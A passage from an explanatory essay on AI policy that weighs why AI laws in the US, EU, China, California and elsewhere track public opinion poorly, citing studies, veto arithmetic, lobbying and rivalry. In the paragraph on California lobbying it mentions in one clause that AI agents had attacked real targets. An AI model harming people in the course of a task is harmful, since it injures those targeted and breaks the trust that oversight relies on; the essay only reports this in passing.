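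Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, so even if they all voted to override, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. No matter how many voters want a federal law, passing one before 2029 therefore depends on either Trump or many Republicans changing their minds.

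### What statistical studies find

Single cases can't show what usually leads to AI laws, and statistical studies haven't settled the question. None of the studies described here includes public support for regulation as a possible cause.

*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* comes closest to testing whether AI laws have followed public demand, because it includes public attention. It compares news coverage and Google searches with a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. These events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to one a month afterwards. Once the analysis included searches, the volume of news coverage did not improve predictions of regulatory events. This fits the idea that news leads to regulation by attracting public attention.

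But the tests couldn't establish whether attention leads to regulation or whether both rose as AI improved. The data are sparse, since 0.15 events a month is only about 14 in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT. Attention to AI is also not the same as demand for regulation. Regulation accelerated during the most positive sustained period of AI coverage in the data, so many of the people searching may have been excited rather than worried.

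McIlvaney tested whether a country's score on an index of electoral democracy predicts how many AI policies it has, using data from 69 countries. More democratic countries tended to have fewer policies on guidance and regulation, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. With 69 countries, the chance of detecting a correlation reaches 80% only if the correlation is about 0.33 or stronger, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Counting policies also gives a voluntary guideline the same weight as a strict law.

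Income also seems to be a weak predictor of when countries adopt laws against online misinformation. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) found that countries with lower GDP per person tended to adopt these laws first, though the correlation was weak at best. The pattern may not apply to AI safety, because some governments use misinformation laws against their critics. The study also counts a 1996 American law as an early example, although that law mainly limited platforms' responsibility for what their users post. Comparing adoption dates can be misleading if laws that protect companies are counted the same as laws that restrain them.

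Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School are studying how AI policies spread between countries and why some governments turn broad principles into concrete commitments. Such work could include public opinion, using the World Risk Poll's 2019 answers in a hazard model to test whether countries where the public was more worried regulated sooner. The answers cover 142 countries and predate every law in the table, so those laws can't have influenced them.

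### Why laws and opinion diverge

Existing legal powers explain the speed of early responses to ChatGPT better than public opinion does. Italy acted about 120 days after ChatGPT's release, using the EU's data protection law. China's rules for generative AI took effect after 258 days and built on its earlier rules for algorithms. Biden's executive order on AI came after 334 days, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act after 373, having started in 2021. A lack of capacity can't be holding back the US or the UK, though. Both have experienced regulators and plenty of lawyers, while Peru, which has far fewer of either, passed a law in 2023.

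Poorer countries can save effort by borrowing from AI laws elsewhere. The rules in Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam all sort AI uses by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. It is too early to know how well the three countries will enforce their rules.

Rivalry between countries explains federal policy in the United States fairly well. Trump argues that guardrails would help China, while Chinese officials have described an American proposal to slow AI development as an attempt to contain their country. Similar fears about competitiveness contributed to the European postponement. But rivalry can also speed up regulation, since one purpose of Biden's order was to get ahead of Chinese and European rules. Fear of losing the industry is not decisive everywhere either, because California, which has the most to lose, was among the first places in the United States to regulate AI.

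Lobbying has clearly mattered in California, where companies helped to defeat one bill and weaken another. Yet they lost the Senate vote 99–1, and by September 2026 several heads of AI companies were themselves calling for stronger safeguards. Companies probably have the most influence when the public isn't paying attention, which makes it hard to separate the effects of lobbying from those of low salience. California's reversal fits both explanations, because the companies' objections to outside audits carried less weight once AI agents had attacked real targets and the public had noticed.

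The contents of the laws are perhaps the best reason to think that experts often lead and the public follows. Campaign messages about jobs did better with Americans than messages about extinction, so if lawmakers simply did what voters asked, AI laws would be mainly about employment. California's SB 53 instead deals with catastrophes, and both it and New York's law focus on the most powerful models. Buzzelli and Sacchi note in Social Europe that the EU's AI Act pays limited attention to AI's wider effects on work. Researchers and some AI companies had warned about catastrophic risks for years, but polls on them became common only after specialists had begun to write the rules.
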